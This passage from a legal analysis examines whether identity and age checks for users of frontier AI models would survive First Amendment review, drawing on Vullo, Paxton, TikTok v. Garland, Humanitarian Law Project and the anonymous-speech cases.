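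The Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed the principle in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), a dispute over gun advocacy. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that a plaintiff must allege conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. The threat need not be explicit, and an offer of leniency can be just as coercive. The NRA's suit failed in 2025, when a federal appeals court held that Vullo had immunity from damages.

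According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), several appeals courts use four factors to distinguish a government official's persuasion from coercion. They consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. A threat of future regulation can count toward a finding of coercion.

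The AI safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 looks voluntary by that standard. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Those commitments do not obviously require a company to identify its users. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. That prospect might make a company feel it had little choice, but companies negotiate most voluntary agreements with possible regulation in view, so a court would probably look for a more specific threat.

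If a Commerce Department official told a developer that the next export directive would spare companies that check passports, that would come much closer to coercion. The department has already used such a directive once, and the promise of lighter treatment would resemble the offer that the NRA accused Vullo of making.

Users might have trouble proving that such a conversation took place. In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was still asking the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Users would also have to show that the pressure caused the ID check. The June directive could not have caused Anthropic's ID policy, which came earlier. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing because they could not trace the removal of their posts to particular officials.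 This was partly because the platforms had already begun removing similar posts on their own.

Users would also have difficulty relying on *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* because the officials in those cases were allegedly trying to suppress ideas they disliked, while an official who pushes for ID checks to prevent cyberattacks is not. Users would have to argue that a check adopted under threat is effectively the government's, and that a court should judge it like a statute with the same terms. That seems right, since the principle in both cases is that officials may not do indirectly what they may not do directly. But it also helps the government, because if a legislature could validly enact the check, pressure to adopt it would be hard to attack on First Amendment grounds, even if that pressure broke other laws.

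Users may have to bring the case themselves. In *Bantam Books* the publishers sued, and the Supreme Court observed that a distributor who loses a few titles has little financial reason to go to court. An AI company that loses a few privacy-minded customers may also have little reason to sue.

### Whose speech is involved

A conversation with an AI model can involve the user's speech, the user's interest in receiving information, and the developer's expression. A court could accept a First Amendment claim based on one of these and reject a claim based on another.

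The user's claim to speak is the simplest. Someone who types an argument or a draft letter into a chatbot is writing, and the First Amendment protects writing even if no one else reads it. It also protects the tools used to write. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, gave the example of such a tax at a September 2026 panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) and said that a language model, like a video camera, is a tool of speech rather than a person.

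The right to receive information comes from a line of cases that includes *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law told the Post Office to hold back "communist political propaganda" mailed from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who had been sent a copy of the *Peking Review*, sued instead of returning the card. The Court struck down the law because it made people perform an official act before they could receive their mail, and many would hesitate to ask for something the government had condemned. The decision rested on the addressee's rights, so the foreign publisher's own rights did not matter.

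*Lamont* is probably the most useful precedent for opponents of the general ID rule. Like that rule, the postal law in *Lamont* left the material available to anyone willing to be identified. Unlike the general ID rule, however, the postal law singled out political content.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking found obscene films instead. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction for possessing them, holding that people have a right to receive information and ideas regardless of their social worth. It soon ruled that government could still ban the distribution of obscenity. The right applies when government comes between a willing supplier and a willing reader, and neither ruling gives anyone a right to make a company supply information.

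The developer's claim is less certain. Barthold (2026) argued in *AI + 1A* that AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. He relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company expresses itself by choosing which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in that case whether the same holds if a company leaves the choice to a large language model. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it is not.

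A challenge to an identity rule probably does not require settling this disagreement, because the rule does not tell developers what their models may write. A developer could still object that the rule keeps it from reaching part of its audience. *Bantam Books* confirmed that freedom of the press covers the circulation of books as well as their publication.

### What courts have decided about model output

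The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output was speech "at this stage". Courthouse News reported that she required the company to explain how chatbots were similar to video games and other protected media, not just compare them.

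Conway left the question open. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center. The ruling is therefore more favorable to users than to developers. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2025) argued that strings of words are plainly speech and that the real uncertainty is who is speaking.

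Conway also ruled that the app was a product for the purposes of claims about its defects, rather than claims about ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check. By that reasoning, a rule about how people gain access to an AI service might concern product design rather than speech. Goldman objected that nobody can discuss the defects of such an app without discussing what it communicates. He also wrote that the First Amendment categorically prohibits mandatory online age checks, a position that *Paxton* contradicted a month later.

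*Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) notes that the parties in *Garcia* settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. A Georgia court decided a defamation suit against OpenAI in the same month as the *Garcia* ruling, but according to *The Listener's First Amendment*, a student law journal article, the court did not decide whether the output was protected.

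Later cases have not settled it either. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI, which challenged the law, has appealed. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the case concerns what a company must disclose about its product, not what the product writes. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow was still contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defense in October, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

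### The argument that access is conduct

Some lawyers would give chatbots much less protection. In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) argued that chatbots resemble tools more than speakers because they respond to individual users. He contrasted them with social media, which people use to debate with neighbors and petition officials, and compared a chatbot to an interactive search engine and a child's diary. In his view, requiring users to open an account places almost no burden on adults' expression, and an age check for all chatbots would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

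Thayer was writing about child safety and did not defend identity checks for every adult. His comparisons to diaries and search engines also support First Amendment objections to such checks. A diary is private, but a law requiring people to show ID before writing in one would burden expression. In 2014, a federal court in New York held that the First Amendment protected a search engine's choice of results.

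A better argument for treating access as conduct starts from *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). Officials in New York State moved to close an adult bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court saw no First Amendment issue, even though closing the store would stop it from selling books, because the prostitution had nothing to do with expression. Banks must also identify their customers, and nobody considers that a speech restriction just because people use the money to buy newspapers. A government could say it wants to know who controls a powerful AI model and does not care what the model writes.

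Under *Arcara*, however, First Amendment review still applies if expressive conduct triggered the penalty or if the law singles out people engaged in expression, as the Minnesota ink tax did. Frontier models also sort invoices and operate software, but much of their output is language that people request to read or use in their own writing. A rule written only for such models looks more like the ink tax than the bookstore closure in *Arcara*. A court may leave open whether First Amendment review applies, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*, where it assumed that review applied and upheld the law.

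### Code and speech integral to crime

Software complicates the distinction because people can read code and computers can execute it. Two appeals courts considered this in 1999 and 2000, in challenges to a federal rule that required a license to publish encryption programs online, which the government treated as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that his source code was protected expression and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The opinion is not binding because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules.

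*Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption code for his students, remains good law in the Sixth Circuit. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government could regulate code for what it does, subject to intermediate scrutiny. A user who asks a model to write or explain a program could rely on *Junger*, though the case is less helpful for someone who wants the model to run the program.

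The First Amendment also does not protect speech that is an integral part of a crime. The Supreme Court established this in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), where a union had picketed an ice company to make it join an illegal boycott. Telling an accomplice which window to break is also unprotected. The exception requires a connection to an actual or intended crime, so a textbook on locks remains protected even though burglars can read it. Defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity are separate exceptions, and AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* argues that they apply to chatbots as they do elsewhere.

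### Four uses of a frontier model

When a woman asks a model about the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, she writes a question and reads an answer. The right to receive information covers this directly, and it is hard to find any conduct in the exchange apart from communication.

A man who asks the same model to help draft a leaflet against his mayor has an even stronger claim, because the leaflet is his own political speech. He chooses the message and decides whether to distribute it. It matters little that the model wrote some of the sentences, just as a politician does not lose protection by hiring a speechwriter.

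Suppose a programmer asks the model to find a security flaw in software she owns and to write code demonstrating it. Under *Junger*, the explanation and the source code are speech. If an AI agent then runs the code against a test copy on her computer, that step is lawful conduct. The exception for speech integral to a crime does not apply because there is no crime. The government could regulate the functional part, but it would still have to account for the burden on the speech.

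The fourth user tells an agent to break into a hospital's network and copy the patient records. His instruction consists of words, but it is an integral part of a computer crime, and the break-in is conduct. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, as Techdirt reported. The difficulty is working out which person. The attacker has no free-speech right to the agent's help, and investigators have an obvious reason to want his name.

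The provider checks a user's identity before it knows which of these people it is dealing with, and the programmer and the attacker may begin with the same question. A court therefore has to consider all the uses a rule covers, not just the crime that prompted it.

The general ID rule covers all four, so the patient and the leaflet writer would have to identify themselves. They are presumably far more typical than the attacker, so the rule mostly burdens speech. The credential rule may lighten that burden, but asking a medical question would still be speech rather than conduct.

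The high-risk tier rule does not affect the patient or the leaflet writer. For cybersecurity, it mainly affects people who want working code or an agent that can act, so it is the closest of the three to a regulation of conduct, though it still applies to the programmer's lawful speech.

The biology part of the tier rule is harder to describe as a regulation of conduct. A model that answers a question about modifying a virus produces an explanation, and a person still has to do the laboratory work. Federal law already punishes teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends or knows that the student will use it for a violent crime. But most researchers who want biology safeguards relaxed aren't planning a violent crime. In the 2010 terrorism case that Thomas cited in *Paxton*, the government also argued that it was regulating conduct, but the Court applied demanding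 review to a ban on training terrorist groups because the plaintiffs would have violated it by communicating a message. A biologist could argue for the same review of an ID requirement triggered by the scientific information she asks for.

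## Two routes to intermediate scrutiny

The biologist would ask for strict scrutiny. A court uses the adequate-tailoring test only after it has chosen intermediate scrutiny, which the government could argue for in two ways. The government could borrow the reasoning of *Paxton*, which starts from a group of people who have no right to the speech in question. Or it could argue that an identity rule is content-neutral, meaning it applies regardless of what anyone says, and rely on *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a national security law.

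### The partial-protection argument

In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court reached intermediate scrutiny in four steps:

1. Some sexual material is obscene from a child's perspective but not from an adult's. The First Amendment protects it for adults but not for minors.
2. A state may therefore bar minors from seeing it.
3. The power to bar them includes the ordinary and appropriate means of enforcing the bar, and asking for proof of age is one of those means.
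4. Nobody, adult or child, therefore has a right to see the material without first proving their age. Any burden on adults is incidental, a side effect of regulating something unprotected.

Justice Thomas compared the last step to *O'Brien*, the draft-card case. Nobody has a right to destroy a government document, so the law against destroying draft cards burdened the protest only incidentally. Under the Texas law, the unprotected act is viewing the material without proof of age.

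Justice Kagan called this circular, because it treats the speech as unprotected to exactly the extent that the state wants to burden it. Eidelman (2025), one of the challengers' lawyers, asked in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* why the First Amendment would require any heightened scrutiny if adults had no right to avoid the check. Thomas's answer was that adults do have a right to the material and that the check burdens that right. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the right never included access without a check.

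Thomas also had to explain why the Court had applied strict scrutiny to earlier laws on sexual material. He classified those laws as bans and the Texas law as a lesser burden. But he accepted in a footnote that a burden on fully protected speech gets the same scrutiny as a ban. If everyone has a full right to ordinary model output, a government cannot get lighter review for a content-based rule just because users can get access by showing ID.

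### Users without a right to the output

To use the *Paxton* argument, a government needs a group for whom ordinary model output is unprotected. Minors are not such a group, except for sexual material. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech unprotected only for children. The Texas age checks for AI tools that produce sexual material therefore fit *Paxton* much better than an age check for every chatbot, as in the GUARD Act, because a 15-year-old has a right to most of what a chatbot writes.

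Foreigners abroad are a better candidate. Congress funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS overseas only if they adopted a policy against prostitution. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that this condition violated the rights of American groups. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), it held that their legally separate foreign affiliates could not make the same claim, because foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution.

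If Congress barred foreigners abroad from using frontier models and made everyone else prove they were not in that group, the government could argue that the excluded users have no right to the output and that the burden on Americans is incidental. This is probably the closest an AI rule can come to the four steps. But the rule would burden adults' access to every subject a model can discuss, not just to one narrow type of speech as the Texas law did. American developers could also assert their own right to reach an audience abroad, which the 2020 decision did not address.

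The general ID rule does not exclude foreigners abroad, since a person in Beijing could satisfy it with a Chinese passport. The government therefore could not call the check a means of enforcing a bar on them.

Foreign nationals inside the United States are in a stronger position. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), a deportation case against an Australian-born union leader, the Supreme Court said that freedom of speech extends to foreigners living in the country. Congress can still limit some of their political activity. In *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011), a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by foreign citizens who were in the country temporarily. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the Supreme Court's 2020 decision on foreign affiliates, reasoned that a country may exclude foreigners from choosing its government, but said the ruling did not cover speech about issues.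 The Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion.

The June 2026 directive covered people such as a Canadian programmer in Seattle who asks a model to find a bug. Her claim to receive the answer is probably about as strong as a citizen's because she is not taking part in an election, although courts tend to defer to the government on immigration and exports.

The remaining group is people with criminal plans, such as someone who wants help breaking into a hospital's network. That person has no right to the help, and the government may forbid companies to give it. But while a shop clerk can tell from a driver's license whether a customer is a minor, an AI provider can't tell from one what a customer intends to do.

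A government could try to use criminal records as a substitute for intent. *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) suggests that this would fail for a general-purpose service. North Carolina had made it a felony for registered sex offenders to use social media sites open to children. The state convicted Lester Packingham, a registered offender, for a Facebook post giving thanks that a court had dismissed his traffic ticket. The Supreme Court struck down the law under intermediate scrutiny because it cut offenders off from so much lawful speech. Since the state could not bar even people convicted of serious crimes from Facebook, a government probably could not bar people from a chatbot merely because they might misuse it.

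### Customs of showing ID

The third step also depends on what counts as an ordinary means of enforcement, which the Court decided largely by custom. Thomas listed things that require proof of age in Texas, including alcohol, lottery tickets, tattoos and fireworks. He added handgun licenses, voter registration and marriage to show that fundamental rights are not exempt. He wrote that age checks for sexual material have long been accepted, and that courts should respect the judgment of generations of legislators that these checks are constitutional.

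Identity checks for AI users have no such history. OpenAI introduced its check in 2025, so a government would have to rely on a custom from another field.

Sales of adult magazines supported the Texas law, but they offer little help here, because the clerk keeps no record of the customer's name.

Banks collect names and keep records. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping duties in the Bank Secrecy Act and found a First Amendment objection by the American Civil Liberties Union premature. The banking custom is long-standing and widely accepted, but opening a bank account is not speech, so the custom shows only that identification is an ordinary way to regulate finance.

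Gun sales are a closer comparison because they involve a constitutional right. A licensed dealer checks the buyer's ID and contacts a federal background-check system, which uses the buyer's name to search for anything that bars them from owning a gun, such as a felony conviction. The general ID rule, by contrast, has no list of people barred from using a model, so the provider would record the name and let the person in. The FBI must also destroy identifying information about approved gun buyers within 24 hours, although dealers keep their own records.

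A library is the natural comparison for someone who wants to read about Parkinson's disease. Libraries usually ask for identification before issuing a borrower's card, mainly so they can get the books back. Most let anyone walk in and read without a card, and nearly every state has a law protecting the confidentiality of borrowing records. This custom favors opponents of a general ID rule.

Export law provides a better precedent for a narrow rule. It treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so companies that work with such technology are used to checking their engineers' nationality. But the regulations exempt published information, and much of what people ask a chatbot for is already published. The practice of checking nationality might support an identity check before someone gets specialized technical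 help that is not publicly available, but it does not extend to medical questions and leaflets.

### How far Paxton reaches

Commentators disagree about whether the reasoning applies outside pornography. Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, argued that it does not. He considered the choice of intermediate scrutiny a workaround, available only because the material was lawful for adults and unlawful for children. He expected politicians to stretch it, as the majority leader of Georgia's state senate already had by saying that a federal judge now had "no choice" but to let the state enforce its social media law.

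Eidelman thinks the decision was wrong as well as narrow. She points out that Thomas had joined the 2004 opinion that applied strict scrutiny to a federal law on the same kind of material. In her view, sexually explicit content is the only category of speech for which adults and minors have different rights, so the reasoning cannot extend to other speech. She takes some comfort from the majority's insistence that laws almost never survive strict scrutiny, which challengers of other laws can quote.

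Thayer, who defends age checks for chatbots, reads the decision more broadly. He relies on James Madison's statement, which Thomas quoted, that a general power includes every particular power needed to carry it out. Thayer infers that if government may restrict a product in the physical world, it may also restrict the digital equivalent.

Even so, Thayer concedes that lawmakers would first have to identify the traditional power they are using. He suggests the power to protect young consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices. He also cites the old rule that a property owner may have to fence a swimming pool because it attracts children. Both examples depend on children's vulnerability, so neither would justify identifying adults.

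The opinion's wording, especially its footnote on fully protected speech, favors the narrow reading. Eidelman may go slightly too far in saying the logic can work only for sexual material, since the 2020 ruling on foreign affiliates shows that rights can also depend on citizenship and location. But a government would still be asking a court to extend *Paxton* well beyond its facts.

### Rulings on app stores and social media

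Texas has since provided the main test outside pornography. Its App Store Accountability Act, Senate Bill 2420, requires app stores to verify the age category of every user in the state. Minors need a parent's consent for each download and each in-app purchase. The law covers almost every app in the stores, including the ChatGPT and Claude phone apps, but not websites, so a Texan can still open a chatbot in a browser without an age check under this law.

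Judge Robert Pitman of the Western District of Texas blocked the law on December 23, 2025, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*. He compared it to a requirement that every bookstore check the age of every customer at the door. He treated *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* as a ruling about material that lacks First Amendment protection for children, and noted that Texas already had a law for that material. The new law also covered newspapers, dictionaries and weather apps.

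Pitman applied strict scrutiny for two reasons. The law exempted some apps, such as those for emergency services and college entrance tests, which he saw as a preference for certain content. Texas had also acknowledged at a hearing that it wanted to shield minors from speech it considered harmful. He added that the law would fail intermediate scrutiny too, because the state had offered no evidence connecting its methods to its goals.

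The appeals court disagreed, for a reason that does not appear in *Paxton*. On June 4, 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel let Texas enforce the law during the appeal (*Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, 2026). It reasoned that the law regulates, at most, commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a transaction. The Supreme Court has applied a form of intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech since 1980. According to the panel, an app store listing proposes a transaction even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. The panel also suggested that the law might not regulate speech at all. It thought the exemption for emergency apps concerned why people need the service rather than what anyone communicates.

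An AI company's sign-up page also proposes a transaction, and many free users provide their data in exchange for access. A government could therefore use the Fifth Circuit's theory to defend an identity check at sign-up. But the lower standard for commercial speech covers advertisements and offers, while the product on sale may be fully protected speech. Pitman made this point with the video game case, in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a law restricting sales. If every sale of speech were only commercial speech, a state could require ID to buy a newspaper and face at most intermediate scrutiny.

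The panel worried that any business could otherwise obtain strict scrutiny by including some speech in what it sells. That concern is reasonable for a bicycle shop but less persuasive for a service whose main product is text. The order is also only a prediction about the appeal, and one of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed with the result without adopting the reasoning.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had sued to stop the law, then went to the Supreme Court. CCIA's *Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026) emphasized how much protected speech its members create and distribute. The State of Texas' *Response to Applications* (2026) repeated the commercial speech argument. On July 6, the justices declined to intervene and gave no reasons (Cobler and Nguyen, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, 2026). The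 Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported the challengers, warned in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026) that the Fifth Circuit's theory threatens large amounts of fully protected speech.

A refusal of this kind leaves the law in force without deciding whether it is constitutional. The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on August 4. Swift (2026) reports in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* that the judges debated whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall, and seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

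Social media cases have not settled the question either. Pitman had blocked parts of an earlier Texas law, House Bill 18, because it restricted minors' access to some digital services based on their content. A Fifth Circuit panel ruled in that case, *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), on July 24. On October 28, the full court voted to rehear the case and vacated the panel's opinion, so it is no longer binding.

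In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent for social media during an appeal. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result but wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional. Three months later, a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a law that bars children under 14 from certain social media platforms. The majority thought the law was probably content-neutral because it covers platforms based on features such as infinite scrolling and on how much time children spend on them. That reasoning does not depend on any group of people lacking rights, and it may be more useful to a government that wants to identify AI users.

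### TikTok and content neutrality

A content-neutral law gets intermediate scrutiny even if it burdens fully protected speech. *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* is the most useful recent example for a government that wants to regulate access to technology for security reasons.

About 170 million Americans used TikTok when Congress passed the law in 2024. The app collected information such as their locations and contacts, and its parent company, ByteDance, was subject to Chinese laws that require companies to assist intelligence agencies. The government feared that China could use the data to blackmail federal employees or spy on businesses. The law barred American app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance sold it.

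The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and held that the TikTok law was content-neutral, because the law depended on who controlled the app and the concern about data was unrelated to the content of the videos. Courts are usually suspicious of a law that singles out one speaker, but TikTok's size and foreign control gave Congress a reason to single it out.

The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw, which is much closer to a concern about content. The Court avoided that problem by finding that Congress would have passed the law over the data concern alone. Thayer concludes that a law about a technology platform does not necessarily invite First Amendment review if its main justification is neutral. That goes further than the Court, which assumed that review applied and carried it out. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the outcome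 but had serious doubts about whether the law was content-neutral.

The general ID rule looks neutral on its face because a user must show ID, and the provider keeps the same record, whether she asks about tax law or religion. Thayer expects courts to treat a requirement for all chatbots as content-neutral, and he is probably right about the text of such a rule. Exemptions could undermine that neutrality. If Congress excused models used for education or customer service, opponents could argue, as Pitman did about the app store law, that it had favored some subjects.

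The government's justification must also be content-neutral, and here the comparison with TikTok is weaker. TikTok's data collection was dangerous regardless of what was in the videos, but the danger from a frontier model often comes from what it writes. When an agent breaks into a hospital's network, the government can cite the intrusion without relying on anything the model wrote. It can't do that when a model explains how to make a virus more contagious, because the danger comes from the explanation itself, and a court may see a rule aimed at that explanation as a rule about content.

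A government would therefore do better to justify the general ID rule as a way to trace people who have already used a model to commit crimes. That purpose would apply equally to fraud, hacking and harassment, and it does not depend on disapproval of any subject. The Court also stressed in *TikTok* that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at another speaker would require a separate analysis. The company in that case was under the influence of a foreign adversary, and the average ChatGPT user is not.

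### Rules triggered by dangerous capabilities

The high-risk tier rule more directly raises the question of whether it is content-based, because people must show ID only if they want fewer restrictions on cyber or biology requests. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) shows how a court might analyze it. The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States had designated a terrorist group, how to use international law to settle disputes and how to petition the United Nations.

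Congress had banned training people in a specific skill and giving advice based on specialized knowledge, but not communicating general knowledge. The Supreme Court reasoned that whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said. Similarly, a model with a biology safeguard will explain to anyone what a virus is but withhold detailed instructions for altering one. If the law required ID for those instructions, whether a user had to show ID would depend on the answer's subject and level of detail.

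The government would reply that it cares about the model's function. The case law is mixed. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a dispute over a church's signs, the Supreme Court warned that a law that defines speech by its function or purpose can still be content-based. Pitman relied on that passage in the app store case. But in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court held that a city could treat billboards for businesses elsewhere differently from signs on a business's own premises. An inspector had to read the sign to know which rule applied, but the message did not otherwise matter. The Court added that a distinction based on function is not always content-based.

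The cyber part of the tier rule can reasonably be described as regulating function. If the rule applies only when a model will run an attack on a live system or produce working exploit code, the trigger is something software can do, and *Junger v. Daley* supports intermediate scrutiny for that kind of regulation. If the rule also applies to explanations of how a type of attack works, it starts to resemble the ban on specialized advice.

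The tier rule is harder for the government to defend for biology, because it would distinguish one scientific topic from others based on what readers might do with the information. A court would probably consider that distinction content-based. Under Thomas's footnote, a content-based burden on fully protected speech gets the same scrutiny as a ban, so it would not help the government to object that the terrorism law was a criminal ban while the tier rule only requires ID.

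A legislature could also attach the ID requirement to the model instead of the request, for example by covering any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That trigger does not depend on content, but the requirement would reach everyone who uses the model. A threshold based on a model's score on a biology test would be less clearly content-neutral. It would apply whatever the user's topic, but opponents could argue that the legislature chose the test because it feared a particular kind of information.

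### The likely standard for each model rule

Content neutrality is the government's best argument for the general ID rule. The *Paxton* argument fails because the rule does not exclude a group that has no right to use the model. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny if the rule had a credible purpose unrelated to content and no exemptions based on subject matter.

The broadest rule would get a more lenient standard than a narrower one because content neutrality protects against favoritism among ideas, and a rule that burdens every topic equally favors none. Its breadth still matters when a court asks whether it burdens substantially more speech than necessary. In *Packingham*, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that North Carolina's law was content-neutral and still struck it down.

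The credential rule has the same coverage and would get the same standard of scrutiny. A credential reduces the burden by letting users reveal less, but it does not change whether the law depends on content.

A court might apply different levels of scrutiny to different parts of the high-risk tier rule. The cyber provisions could get intermediate scrutiny if they cover working code and automated action, while the biology provisions would probably face strict scrutiny. The *Paxton* argument does not support intermediate scrutiny for either, because most people who want the safeguards relaxed have a right to the information, and an ID does not show which users plan a crime.

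If both arguments failed, the government could try the Fifth Circuit's commercial speech theory, at least until it was rejected on full appeal or by the Supreme Court. Otherwise the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. National security would almost certainly count as a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about whether some less restrictive measure would work equally well.

The government would have a better chance than usual. The terrorism law survived demanding review in 2010, partly because the Supreme Court deferred to the executive branch's view of the facts. In December 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington assumed that strict scrutiny applied to the TikTok law and still upheld it. But both laws targeted identified foreign threats. In the terrorism case, the Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could punish independent speech or extend the ban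 to support for domestic organizations. A case about a biologist at an American university who works with no foreign group would be far from those facts.

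## What a user gives up by being identified

Under intermediate or strict scrutiny, a court would have to consider how heavily an ID requirement burdens the biologist and everyone else who has done nothing wrong. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court called proof of age a modest burden. Proving identity can feel the same to the user, since both may involve photographing a driver's license, but the main differences come after the check.

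| | Age check under the Texas law | General ID rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the company learns | That the visitor is at least 18, though a license also shows a name and address | Who the user is |
| How long it keeps the information | It may not retain identifying information | As long as the law requires |
| What it can join the information to | Nothing, if it obeys the retention ban | The account and every conversation saved under it |
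| Who else can obtain it | Nobody, if it obeys the retention ban | Its contractors, the government on lawful request, parties to lawsuits, and hackers |

The link between a user's name and their saved conversations matters most, and the general ID rule gives the company a reliable way to make it. A conversation may reveal a great deal, but if no name is attached, a reader has to work out who it is about. The name alone reveals only that the person uses a chatbot, as more than a billion people do.

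Companies do not fully control how long they keep either kind of record. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the *New York Times* copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI had to do this until late September. Anthropic does not state on its help page how long Persona may keep ID images. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

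### One user and three questions

Suppose a nurse has a free chatbot account under an email address that does not contain her name. In one week she asks whether her blackouts could be epilepsy, how to start a union at her hospital, and how to complain about the state agency that inspects the hospital and licenses its nurses.

After a Texas-style age check, the company knows that an adult asked these questions. It probably also has her IP address, so investigators might trace her through her internet provider. That takes several steps, and any of the companies involved may have deleted its records or may contest the request.

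Under the general ID rule, the company has her verified name, date of birth and photo. The rule requires it to disclose only the identity record, but officials can seek the conversations separately. A 1986 federal law on stored communications generally lets them obtain a subscriber's name with a subpoena and requires a warrant for the contents of messages, though how it applies to chatbots is uncertain.

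Officials can also start with a conversation and try to identify the user. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported on the first known federal warrant used to seek information from OpenAI about a user based on his prompts. Investigators suspected him of running child abuse websites, and he had told an undercover agent about some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character. Under the general ID rule, a similar warrant would give investigators a verified name.

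The nurse's three questions expose her to different people. Federal health privacy law binds doctors and insurers but generally not the company behind a consumer chatbot, and a leak could reveal her possible epilepsy to an employer. Federal labor law forbids the hospital from firing her for organizing, but she would have to enforce that right after losing her job. The third question concerns a government agency, and the government may also request her identity record. Annoyance at a complaint would not ordinarily give the agency lawful grounds for a request, but she may still hesitate because the agency controls her license.

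### Anonymous speech and association

The Supreme Court has long treated that kind of hesitation as a First Amendment injury. In the 1950s, Alabama's attorney general tried to force the NAACP out of the state and demanded its membership lists. Members faced threats of violence and economic reprisals. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Court held that the state could not have the lists, because exposing the members could restrain association as effectively as more direct measures.

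*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) protected an individual author's anonymity. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some had her name on them, and others were signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". The state elections commission fined her $100 because Ohio required a name and address on campaign literature. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the Court that an author's decision to stay anonymous is part of the freedom of speech, whether she fears retaliation or simply wants privacy.

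Ohio argued that names helped it find people who committed fraud or libel. Stevens replied that Ohio already punished false campaign statements directly, and that its rule also covered leaflets with nothing false in them. He added that a dishonest author could print a false name. But he accepted that a state's enforcement needs might justify "a more limited identification requirement". A government that wanted AI users' names to trace criminals would make much the same argument as Ohio, for a rule that covers far more than campaign literature.

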